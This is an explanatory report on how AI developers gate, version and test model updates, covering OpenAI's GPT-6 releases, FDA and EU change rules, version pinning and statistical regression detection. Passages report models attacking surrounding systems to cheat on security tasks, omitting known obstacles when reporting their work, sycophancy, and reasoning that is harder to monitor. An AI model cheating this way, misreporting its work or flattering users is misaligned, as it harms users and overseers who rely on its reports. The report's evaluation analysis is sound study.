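OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks before the GPT-6.1 decision. The accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI therefore released one model with a known regression but not the next. This raises the question of what rule would produce both decisions, because developers and users can predict or check a gate's decisions only if they know its rule.

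The simplest rule would block any model that gets worse at anything important. GPT-6 Astra would have failed it. Few large updates would pass, because a model tested on hundreds of behaviors will nearly always do worse on some of them.

A second possible rule is that a new model must be safer overall. GPT-6 Astra had a good case for release under that rule. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, it was flagged for serious misbehavior roughly half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes another test, which gave the models very hard security tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. By contrast, GPT-6.1 Astra's reported improvement was in persistence, and both of its reported regressions were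 in safety.

This rule is difficult to apply because someone must decide how much one behavior counts against another. Trading away monitoring is especially problematic because it is one way a company learns how its model behaves. If a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor, a low count of detected misbehavior is weaker evidence that the model behaves well.

OpenAI may also have considered whether safeguards outside the model could compensate for a regression. It released GPT-6 Astra with added monitoring of all external use that involved tools, after delaying parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. A comparable safeguard against an agent that misreports its work to users would be harder to build, because software would have to check every report against what the agent did.

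GPT-6.2 complicates all of these explanations. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend. But the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This is also a regression in honest reporting, though perhaps milder than GPT-6.1's, and OpenAI released the models anyway. The models also became easier to trick into giving harmful help, and OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse.

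A minimum standard, under which a model may get somewhat worse as long as it stays above a certain level, best fits all three decisions. Jain's statement that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests such a standard. An outsider would need to know where the bar was and how each model scored to check the decisions. A fixed bar, like a frozen baseline, would at least catch a series of small declines.

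Mowshowitz doubts that steady scores are reassuring. Models are getting better at recognizing tests and their tasks are getting harder, so he takes similar results from a newer model as a sign that safety is not keeping up. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

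### Slow gates and large bundles

A gate delays good changes along with bad ones. While OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company, users went without its improvement on laziness. But the delay need not be long. OpenAI published safety results for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covered an update to those two models on October 7, with sections on hallucination, mental health and deceiving users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, and results for GPT-6.2 followed on November 17. These dates are 15 to 22 days apart, which suggests that a large company can evaluate and document a release about every three weeks. However, these were different models, and the two Astra releases, on September 3 and November 17, were 75 days apart.

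A more serious cost is that expensive reviews encourage large bundles. Suppose that a company's engineers finish λ changes a week, that each review costs *F*, and that each week of waiting costs *h* per change. If the company releases every *T* weeks, a change waits *T*/2 weeks on average, and the total cost per week is

*F*/*T* + λ*hT*/2.

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*F*/λ*h*). With four changes a week, a review that takes 32 days of work, and a loss equal to one day of work for each week a change waits, the best interval is four weeks, and each release contains 16 changes. If the company can reduce the review to eight days of work, the best interval falls to two weeks and each release contains eight changes. Quadrupling the work of a review therefore doubles the number of changes in each release. The formula leaves out the work of finding a fault among many changes, which is a reason to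 release somewhat sooner than *T*.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, and OpenAI attributed the fault to some of them acting together. So the example that best supports a release gate also shows what can go wrong when changes are held and released together. A company can reduce this problem by reviewing changes in smaller groups, but only if it makes each review less work.

Gates also miss faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI now tests for sycophancy because it once released a sycophantic model, and its tests may not cover the next unexpected fault either. The tests themselves can also be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that on September 22, 19 days after the launch, the company corrected the model's results on a set of health questions because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. An earlier revision of the card cautions that the absence of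 observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

Developers can catch more problems by adding checks before a model reaches the public. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block even internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more of its staff could use the model as a coding agent. Staff can find faults by using the model without exposing customers to it, though their work covers only part of what the public does with ChatGPT.

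### Approving a range of changes in advance

Supporters of release gates argue that gates need not be slow. A company or regulator can review a range of future updates once, then allow any update within that range without a separate review.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a release gate for medical software. The maker of a medical device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement fits poorly with software that improves as it learns from new data. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so that changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

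The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI software, finalized in December 2024, recommends that each plan have three parts. The first is a description of the planned changes, including whether the maker will apply them manually or automatically and whether every device will get the same version. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing its performance and delivering updates to users. The third is an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of how the changes affect one another.

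The FDA recommends that a device maker's plan for future changes include only a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the device must keep its intended use. The maker should not release a new version that fails the plan's criteria. A significant change to the plan generally requires a new submission. When another company asks the FDA to approve a similar device by comparison with this one, the law requires the agency to use the version that existed before any changes under the plan as the baseline.

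An early example was Caption Guidance, software authorized by the FDA in February 2020 that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. Its maker used a change control plan to cover future modifications. A hypothetical case in the FDA's 2019 discussion paper shows the limits of such a plan. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows the maker to retrain it and release a version that gives fewer false alarms without missing more cases of instability. If the maker finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, it needs a new review before offering that function, because the plan covers only detection.

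TikTok's weekly gate for its query rewriter resembles such a plan, although no regulator approved it. The gate worked because a query rewriter does only one task. It is much harder to write down the intended use of a general chatbot, or to list everything that must not get worse.

A plan of this kind might have helped OpenAI in April 2025, but only by showing that the update needed close attention. If the plan had covered retraining with existing reward signals, the new thumbs signal would have fallen outside it and gone to full review. Someone would still have needed to test for sycophancy or act on the testers' unease during that review.

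The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. These systems must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on the market and again after any substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation, along with how the system will stay compliant.

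For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider does the assessment itself. So the provider often sets its own range of permitted changes, whereas the FDA has to agree to a device maker's plan.

The Act originally set these requirements to apply from August 2, 2026, or from August 2, 2027, for AI in products such as medical devices that already had to meet EU safety law. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028.

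### When an update requires a new report

A general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT is not automatically a high-risk system, and different rules cover it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. By the time these developers release a new model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

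SB 53 requires the larger developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide when a modification is large enough to need a report, but it does not define "substantially modified." A company could judge every five-hour update to be minor and never publish a report, even if the updates added up to a very different model. The law also creates no waiting period, because a developer can publish its report at the moment of release.

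The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Its guidelines treat a provider's later training of its own model as part of the same model's life cycle, so an update does not legally create a new model. A different company that modifies the model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Small updates use far less than that. If each of the 256 chips that Han and colleagues used performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a two-day training round takes about 1.8 × 10²² operations. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would need almost 1,900 such rounds to reach a third.

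The EU's code of practice for these models, which companies can sign to show they comply with the Act, comes closer to covering gradual change. For models that could pose large-scale risks, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why those risks are acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to believe something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include further post-training that materially changes the model's abilities. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish a full new risk assessment before offering the changed model in the EU.

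This test can catch the combined effect of small updates because it depends on whether the original explanation still holds, not on the size of the latest change. Suppose a company argues that a model is safe because it scores below 50 on a test of hacking ability, and the model scores 40 at release. If each update adds one point, the first nine may require no action, but the tenth breaks the argument. The company would notice only if it kept running the hacking test. The code therefore also calls for lighter evaluations at points signatories choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training.

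Both sets of rules concern extreme harms more than everyday behavior. SB 53's risk summaries cover events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The code names four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An update that made a chatbot more flattering would probably trigger a new assessment only if the company saw a risk of large-scale manipulation.

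The code also requires signatories to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. This deadline applies however a company classifies its updates, so one that released a new checkpoint of its most capable model every few hours and considered each one minor would normally still have to reassess the model twice a year.

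## The case for letting users choose when to switch versions

The third view lets customers decide when their model changes, whereas the provider decides under either a fast cycle or a strict release gate. A business that builds a product on a hosted model depends on it much as a program depends on a library, a package of code that someone else maintains. Programmers usually record the exact version of each library they use, so a program keeps running the old version until its developers choose to switch, even if the maintainers release ten new ones in a month.

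In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) argue that businesses need similar control over hosted models because a provider's tests cannot cover what each application requires. If a provider reports that a new version writes better code, a billing company still doesn't know whether the model will keep producing invoices in the exact format its software requires.

If old versions stay available, a provider can release updates often without disturbing customers who prefer to wait. Customers can also trace changes more easily. Suppose a school builds a math app on a hosted model and switches versions on a day when it changes nothing else. If the explanations get worse by more than chance would explain, the new version is probably responsible, and the school can go back by entering the old version's name. It still won't know which of the provider's changes caused the problem,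 and if it skips a year of updates, it will get them all at once when it switches.

### What a version name guarantees

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let API customers choose a model by name, but they differ in how strictly they tie a name to one version. Anthropic has the strictest rule, under which a name never moves to an updated version, except for the aliases of some older models. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved an alias to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and it advised customers to use the full dated names in finished products.

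OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only the name gpt-6-astra under snapshots and aliases, so customers have no dated version to choose. OpenAI also changes some models without a new version number. In May 2026 it updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API to make answers easier to read, with fewer bullet points.

Google gives its models four kinds of names. Stable names "usually don't change," and Google recommends them for most finished products. It can withdraw preview models with two weeks' notice. Names containing "latest" are aliases that Google switches to the new model with each release, also after two weeks' notice. Google doesn't promise that experimental names will be stable.

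All three companies eventually retire old versions, so customers can put off a switch only for a limited time. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized ones, but previews may get only two weeks. It can retire models sooner for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

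On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced the retirement of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot dated September 29, 2025. It stopped serving the model on November 30, 2026, about 14 months after the snapshot date. OpenAI's August 2025 GPT-5 snapshot will have lasted 16 months when it shuts down on December 11, 2026. In October 2026, however, OpenAI gave API customers using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months' notice, half its usual minimum for generally available models.

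After an Anthropic model's retirement date, requests to it fail with an error. When Google retires a model, it sometimes sends requests for that model to another one instead. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that requests for gemini-3.5-flash now went to gemini-3.6-flash, and requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had become generally available only 56 days earlier, and Google's documentation had used gemini-3.5-flash as its example of a stable name.

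Google made a larger switch in December. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, Google redirected gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash on December 1, after 29 days' notice. In September, Google had told customers that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and it would serve them until further notice. The replacement came from the company's Flash line, had different prices, and required some customers to change their code.

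A redirect keeps a customer's product running, which helps if the developers missed the announcement. But an error is usually obvious within minutes, while the replacement model may give slightly worse answers for weeks before anyone connects them to the switch.

Customers can also check the information returned with each answer. OpenAI has offered a system fingerprint, a code that represents the backend configuration running the model. In the forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a user described sending the same model four requests and getting two different codes. A provider can run several configurations at once, so a new code does not prove that anything changed, and if something did change, the code doesn't show what. Google's responses include the name of the model version but don't identify the software and hardware running it. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25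 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a developer used that name to check whether a redirect had taken effect.

### A dated name that moved

On April 4, 2025, Google released a model as gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. On May 6 it released a newer version, whose name ended in 05-06, and redirected the old name to it. Kilpatrick (2025) announced the change for Google in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* and told developers they didn't need to do anything. The new version was better at coding and made fewer errors in function calling, which models use to operate other software. On June 26 Google redirected both names to the stable gemini-2.5-pro, so the original name had pointed to three different models in less than twelve weeks.

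Google announced each redirect, so none was a silent change as defined here, but some customers missed the news. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a developer received an email about the end of the May version. They thought they were using the March version and asked what would happen to it. Another user replied that the March version had been gone for weeks, except on Vertex, Google's cloud service.

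In Google's defense, it had labeled the model a "preview", so customers had some warning that it might not last. But the date in the name suggested that the name would refer to the March version for as long as it worked. Google could have been consistent with both parts of the name by shutting the model down and letting requests fail.

The redirect also made old records misleading. A developer who logged only the requested model name would see the same name on May 5 and May 7, although different models had answered. If the answers got worse between those days, the developer might blame their own prompt or a change in users' questions.

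Similarly, Google announced on February 26, 2026, that it would shut down gemini-3-pro-preview on March 9, 11 days later. It then pointed the name to gemini-3.1-pro-preview. A dated name is therefore only as reliable as the provider's policy for it, and customers should record the version that produced each response as well as the one they requested.

### How a better model can break what worked

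It may seem odd to keep an older model when a new one scores higher. But an average score doesn't show which answers changed. A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If *n* is the share of items that flip to wrong and *p* is the share that flip to right, then

new accuracy = old accuracy − *n* + *p*.

Suppose a company tests two versions of a model on 1,000 questions, and accuracy rises from 80 to 82 percent. The new version correctly answers 70 questions that the old one got wrong, but it misses 50, or one in 16, of the 800 that the old one got right.

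Businesses feel these losses more than the gains because they build products around what already works. If a developer tried many ideas on the old version and kept only the ten that worked, an update can't fix any of those ten, but it can break them. If each has a one in 16 chance of breaking independently, the chance that at least one breaks is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48 percent.

Some answers flip between right and wrong by chance. A model that answers a question correctly nine times out of ten has a 9 percent chance of getting it right on one run and wrong on the next, even without an update. To estimate how many flips an update caused, a tester can first run the old version twice and count how often its answers flip.

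Developers can also train a new model to produce fewer negative flips. Yan and colleagues proposed positive-congruent training in 2021 for image classifiers, which are models that assign labels to pictures. The new model learns from the correct labels as usual, but it also incurs a penalty for differing from the old model. In simplified form, training reduces

*L* + λ(α + β*c*)*D*,

where *L* is the ordinary error on an image and *D* is the difference between the two models' predictions. The value of *c* is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and λ, α and β set the strength of the penalty. If α is 1 and β is 5, a difference counts six times as much on images that the old model got right. The new model therefore has a strong reason to keep the old model's correct answers and more freedom to fix its mistakes.

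Apple's MUSCLE (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to language models by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, to make the new version more compatible with the old one. Echterhoff and colleagues found, as Chishti and colleagues note, that an update can make a model worse on particular items even as its average performance improves.

Both methods need examples with known answers. A provider can reduce flips on the examples it has, but it usually doesn't have a customer's private prompts. Right and wrong are harder to define for qualities like tone. Keeping the new model close to the old one can also limit how much it improves.

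In 2025 Liu and colleagues proposed basing version numbers on behavioral fingerprints, which are compact summaries of how a model performs across many tasks. Customers could then tell from the version number when the summary had changed a lot and they should test carefully. Chishti and colleagues object that this works only for people who control the model's versions, and that a general summary can miss what matters to a particular application.

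### Testing before the switch

Chishti and colleagues want customers to do this testing themselves. Their framework begins with a production contract, a list of what the model must do for a particular product, with measurable limits. The customer builds a set of tests grouped by risk and scores each group separately, so that gains in one group, such as code, cannot offset failures in another, such as invoices. Each test runs several times, and the customer records the model's name and the time. A compatibility gate compares the results with the contract and triggers a review if any group falls short.

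Their example is an assistant that writes code for software that uses databases. More than 95 percent of its code must pass the tests, every output in JSON (a strict text format that other programs can read) must be valid, and security checks must find no violations. If a new version fails only the JSON requirement, the team might rewrite the prompt, change the surrounding workflow or fall back on another model, then test again.

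Chishti and colleagues tried the approach on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about login functions, data checks and structured output, entered them by hand in Claude's web interface, and ran each three to five times. Database and login functions stayed stable, but JSON tasks varied more between models. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python.

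In another case, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that an unannounced infrastructure change was responsible. Chance could also explain it, since they saw identical prompts pass on one run and fail on another. The web interface also makes such changes hard to identify because it shows no fixed version identifier and Anthropic can revise its system prompt.

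The trial supports testing risks separately, since a single overall score could have hidden the JSON problems. It does not show that customers who use such a gate have fewer failures. Some comparisons were between small and large models, which differ for reasons unrelated to updates.

Chishti and colleagues set their limits by intuition and leave open how to choose them well. If a customer ran 25 JSON prompts five times each, a model that followed the format 99 percent of the time would produce 125 valid outputs only 28 percent of the time, assuming independent runs. A rule that required perfection would usually reject that model, even if it were the version the customer already used. A perfect result would not be conclusive either, because a model that fails 2 percent of the time would still pass about 8 percent of such tests.

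Repeated testing costs money, and small customers may lack the staff to write good tests. They also have to find testing tools. In June 2026, OpenAI told customers it would shut down its evaluation service on November 30 and recommended they move to another product, Promptfoo.

Customers can reject an update that fails their tests only while the old version is available. If a new Claude model fails, a customer can stay on the old one until its retirement, which may be 60 days away. But if a provider redirects a model name to a new version, customers using that name get the new version even if it fails their tests.

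### How many versions a provider can keep

Old versions occupy chips that a provider could use for newer versions. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity. It acknowledges that retirement forces users to move and deprives researchers of models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again someday. In September 2026, Google limited access to its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, also to save capacity.

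The number of old versions in service is roughly the release rate multiplied by how long the provider supports each one. A provider that releases five major updates a year and supports each for six months would have two or three old versions in service at a time. With the same support period, releasing a checkpoint every five hours, the fastest rate at which Cursor updates Composer, would mean about 880. If each version needed at least eight chips to run, those versions would occupy about 7,000 chips, many of them mostly idle.

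A provider that keeps every old version available cannot update as often as it likes. It could offer its fast updates under an alias and freeze one checkpoint a month for customers who want stability. If it supported each frozen version for six months, it would have only six to run at a time. But each switch from one frozen version to the next would combine about 146 updates if the provider updated every five hours, and a customer who found a fault could not test the versions in between.

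Customers who stay on old versions also provide less useful feedback for training, because they are reacting to outputs from an older model than the one being trained. A provider that relies on live feedback therefore needs enough people to use the newest version.

### Safety fixes and people who use chat apps

A software team that never updates its libraries keeps the security holes in them, and users who stay on an old model similarly keep its flaws. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognize signs of emotional distress more accurately and direct people to crisis resources. If every ChatGPT user could have stayed on the earlier version, some people in distress would have missed the improvement, including some who preferred how the old model talked to them.

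If users had been able to choose when to switch versions, those who stayed on the previous one would have avoided the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. But users who enjoyed the flattery might have kept the faulty version even after OpenAI found the problem. A provider can reduce this risk by reserving the right to withdraw a dangerous version quickly, as OpenAI does in its notice policy. It can also update the safety classifiers around a model without changing the model's weights. This gets some fixes to users on old versions, but their service can then change without their consent.

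People who use chat apps have much less choice than API customers. In May 2026, OpenAI offered its older o3 and GPT-4.5 models in ChatGPT only to paying users, through the settings. It gave o3 users 90 days' notice of retirement and GPT-4.5 users 30 days. When it retired GPT-5.1 in March, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. OpenAI lets business and education workspaces turn on some older models, but only for a limited transition period. Companies sometimes keep a model available longer after users complain, as when OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o after removing it (OpenAI, 2026).

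More choice might not help most chat users. A company can run hundreds of tests before it switches, but someone who asks ChatGPT about dinner plans has no practical way to compare two versions. The provider's testing and its ability to reverse a bad update matter more to them than a choice of versions.

### Changes that a pinned name does not stop

Users who choose a particular model can still get different behavior when the provider changes its settings. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking for ChatGPT users who had selected the "Extended" setting, while the names of the model and the setting stayed the same. It restored the earlier level on February 4, 25 days later.

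API customers can keep more of these settings constant, but they do not control the provider's routers, chips or serving software. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and found likely changes at several providers. A customer who pins a model therefore still needs to repeat some tests after the switch, even if the provider has announced no changes.

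Customers who need more control can run a model themselves. OpenAI released two models with downloadable weights in August 2025, partly for teams that wanted to use their own infrastructure. These teams can keep the weights, software and hardware unchanged for as long as they like. But they have to pay for the machines, install their own safety fixes, and usually give up access to the most capable models.

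## How long it takes to tell a regression from noise

Under all three approaches, someone has to decide whether a new version is worse than the old one or only looks worse by chance. This requires data from enough conversations, and the time it takes to collect them limits how often a company can update a model and still know what each update did.

Consider a chat service with a million conversations a day. In 10 percent of them the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up, such as "that's not what I asked." The company wants to know whether a new checkpoint has raised that rate to 10.3 percent, so it runs an A/B test. A common rule of thumb gives the number of conversations it needs:

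*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/δ².

Here *n* is the number of conversations in each group, *p* is the rate of dissatisfied follow-ups averaged over the two groups, and δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. Both *p* and δ are written as fractions, so a difference of 0.3 percentage points is 0.003. The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much a yes-or-no outcome varies by chance.

The 16 comes from the choice of significance level and power. A 5 percent significance level means an update with no effect triggers an alarm 5 percent of the time. With 80 percent power, the test detects a real difference of size δ 80 percent of the time. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors on the normal curve. The square of their sum is doubled because both groups contribute noise, so the result is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7, which the rule rounds up.

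For a rise of 0.3 points, the formula gives about 160,000 conversations per group. A change of 0.3 points is realistic for an update, since the 3.13 percent relative fall that Jackson and colleagues reported at Cursor would be 0.31 points on this service. A single five-hour checkpoint probably changes the rate by less.

### What five hours of data can show

In five hours the service handles about 208,000 conversations, so even if the company splits them in half, each group has only 104,000. A test of that size would miss a 0.3-point rise more than a third of the time. The smallest rise it could detect with the usual 80 percent power is 0.37 points.

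The time needed depends heavily on the size of the regression, because halving δ quadruples *n*. With an even split of a million conversations a day, the service would need:

| Rise in dissatisfied follow-ups | Conversations per group | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 15,000 | 43 minutes |
| 0.3 points | 160,000 | 8 hours |
| 0.1 points | 1.4 million | 3 days |
| 0.02 points | 36 million | 72 days |

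A five-hour cycle is therefore long enough to catch a serious fault on a service this large. A service with 10,000 conversations a day would need about three hours to collect as many conversations as the large one does in two minutes, and a month to detect the 0.3-point rise.

The formula also somewhat underestimates the data needed because it treats conversations as independent, when one impatient user may send dissatisfied messages in every conversation. If each user has five conversations and the correlation between them is 0.1, the company needs 40 percent more data, or about 225,000 conversations per group. Reactions also take time to arrive. With a delay of up to an hour, as at Cursor, results for the last hour of each test would be incomplete.

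A regression confined to one topic takes far fewer conversations to detect if the company measures that topic separately. Suppose a checkpoint worsens only algebra answers, which make up 1 percent of conversations, and dissatisfaction with them rises from 10 to 15 percent. Dissatisfaction across the whole service then rises by 0.05 percentage points, which takes 5.8 million conversations per group to detect. If the company counts algebra separately, it needs only 700 algebra conversations per group, and each group would have more than 1,000 within five hours. But the company would have to track algebra before it knew that algebra was the problem, along with many other topics that turn out to be fine.

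### Small declines that add up

The small regression in the last row of the table is a bigger problem for frequent updates. If a checkpoint raised dissatisfaction by 0.02 points, hardly anyone would notice, and the company would need 72 days to detect the rise. On a five-hour cycle, it would release almost 350 more checkpoints in that time.

If 34 updates in a week each have the same small effect, together they add about 0.7 points. That rise is easy to detect against a frozen baseline from the start of the week, with about 32,000 conversations per group. The combined effect is 34 times as large as that of a single update, so detecting it takes roughly a thousandth of the data.

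Ordinary software has the same problem. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) of Netflix describe a "strong concern" that small regressions accumulate until they substantially degrade the service. Netflix tests each release candidate against a copy of the previous version.

A company can use a frozen baseline with live users by keeping a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version while everyone else gets the updates. The holdout can be small because the other group is large. If it held 2 percent of the example service's users, one day of conversations at the end of the week would be enough to detect the 0.7-point rise.

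People in the holdout don't get the week's improvements. The comparison measures only the combined effect of the 34 updates, so it can't show which of them caused a regression.

### Thirty-four false alarms a week

A company that tracks more metrics will catch more regressions, but it will also get more false alarms. Suppose it tests each of the week's 34 updates on 20 metrics, such as dissatisfied follow-ups, failed tool calls and abandoned conversations. At a significance level of 5 percent, about 34 of those 680 tests will give a false alarm even if no update has any effect.

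About half of those false alarms will look like improvements, which leaves 17 apparent regressions to investigate. If the metrics are independent, about 40 percent of harmless updates will have at least one apparent regression. Rolling back every such update would discard a lot of good work, but a team that learned to ignore the alarms might miss a real regression.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 metrics, each test would use 0.25 percent instead of 5 percent. This keeps the chance of any false alarm on a harmless update below 5 percent, but the company needs almost twice as many conversations to detect the same regression. Detecting the 0.3-point rise would take about 300,000 conversations per group, or more than 14 hours of traffic. Correcting for all 680 tests in the week would take nearly three times as many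 conversations as making no correction.

A less strict correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. A company that accepted a rate of one in ten would miss fewer real regressions than under Bonferroni's rule, but it would still need more data than for a single test.

Companies can also reduce the number of tests, for example by choosing in advance two or three metrics that can block a release and using the others only to help explain a problem. But the GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed its A/B test and was still sycophantic, so the choice of metric can matter more than the amount of data.

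### Stopping a bad release early

Waiting for a full sample is hard when a fault may be harming users. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix's developers, hoping to catch regressions early, repeatedly ran tests designed to be used only once per experiment. Each extra run adds another chance of a false alarm. If a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent is run ten times at even intervals, it gives at least one false alarm about 19 percent of the time.

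A sequential test requires stronger evidence at each check, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent no matter how often people check. A release that doubles the error rate can trigger an alarm within minutes, but a small regression takes longer to confirm than it would with one test at a planned time.

Lindon and colleagues designed their sequential test to compare whole distributions, because averages can hide the regressions that matter most. For example, Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. Two versions can have the same average delay while one leaves more people waiting a very long time. A chatbot could likewise answer most requests a little faster but leave a few users waiting for minutes.

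Their method estimates, for every possible delay, the share of users who wait no longer than that. It draws a band around each version's estimates and reports a difference when the bands separate. For a sample of fixed size *n*, the band extends above and below the estimate by

√(ln(2/α)/(2*n*)),

where α is the chance that the true curve leaves the band. With 104,000 conversations per group and a total error rate of 5 percent shared between two bands, each extends 0.46 points either way. The estimates have to differ by more than 0.92 points somewhere before the bands separate, and the sequential version needs wider bands still. A team that cares about one simple rate can detect smaller changes by testing that rate alone.

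A sequential test also needs a stopping rule for harmless releases, or it could run forever. Lindon and colleagues added one that stops the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter, which also lets developers work out the largest sample they could need.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides a sequential test for counts of logged events, such as errors or successful sign-ins. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes a method that speeds up testing by removing variation the company could have predicted from information it had before the test. The method clearly shortened a test on data from a video streaming release. If the earlier information explains a share *R*² of the variation in an outcome, the required sample shrinks by about that share. To detect the 0.3-point rise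 in five hours, the example service would have to predict about 36 percent of the variation in who sends a dissatisfied message, which would be difficult because that depends so much on the individual conversation.

### Exposing a few users first

Most companies limit the damage from a bad release by releasing each new version to a small share of users and then raising the share in steps. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes this process at LinkedIn, which ran more than 5,000 experiments a year. An average experiment had four steps of about six days each, so a change took almost a month to reach everyone. Teams waited nearly as long at 5 percent of users as at 50 percent.

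A more even split of users between the two versions would have avoided much of that waiting. If a share *q* of users gets the new version, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is lowest when *q* is one half. In the running example, detecting the 0.3-point rise takes about eight hours with an even split, 1.7 days with 5 percent of users on the new version, and more than eight days with 1 percent.

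Testing a change on a smaller group does not always reduce harm, either. Xu and colleagues describe a change that cuts revenue by 1 percent. A two-day test on 50 percent of users would detect the loss, and it would lose less revenue than a two-week test on 10 percent, which would miss it.

Their framework, named for speed, quality and risk, has four phases:

1. A small share of users gets the change, only to check for serious problems. The team raises the share as soon as the risk looks small, without waiting for statistical significance.
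2. Half of users get the change for at least a week, so that the team can measure its effect.
3. If engineers are worried about load on the servers, they raise the share in short steps of a day or less.
4. If there is a clear question about long-term effects, a small group, such as 5 percent of users, stays on the old version, usually for more than a month.

The last two are optional. The second phase lasts a week because a one-day test overrepresents heavy users, who are more likely to appear on any given day, and because some reactions fade as people get used to a change. Sample size has little to do with it, since Xu and colleagues found that running longer than a week added little precision for almost all of LinkedIn's metrics. The problems with short tests would remain even with a billion conversations a day, so they are a stronger argument against five-hour tests than sample size is.

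If the first phase takes a day and the second takes a week, a company that tests updates one at a time can release about 45 a year. LinkedIn managed thousands because it ran many experiments at the same time. A company that builds each checkpoint from the previous one, using users' latest reactions as training data, can't run tests in parallel as easily, because the next checkpoint doesn't exist until the current one has been in use.

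### How much an unchanged model varies

Offline evaluations avoid the wait for users, but they are also noisy, because the same model can answer the same question differently. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured this by sending identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. At a temperature of 0, a setting meant to make a model choose its most likely next token every time, the number of distinct answers was 24 percent of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini (about seven in 30) and 9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B (about three in 30). At a temperature of 0.7, which allows more randomness, almost every answer was different.

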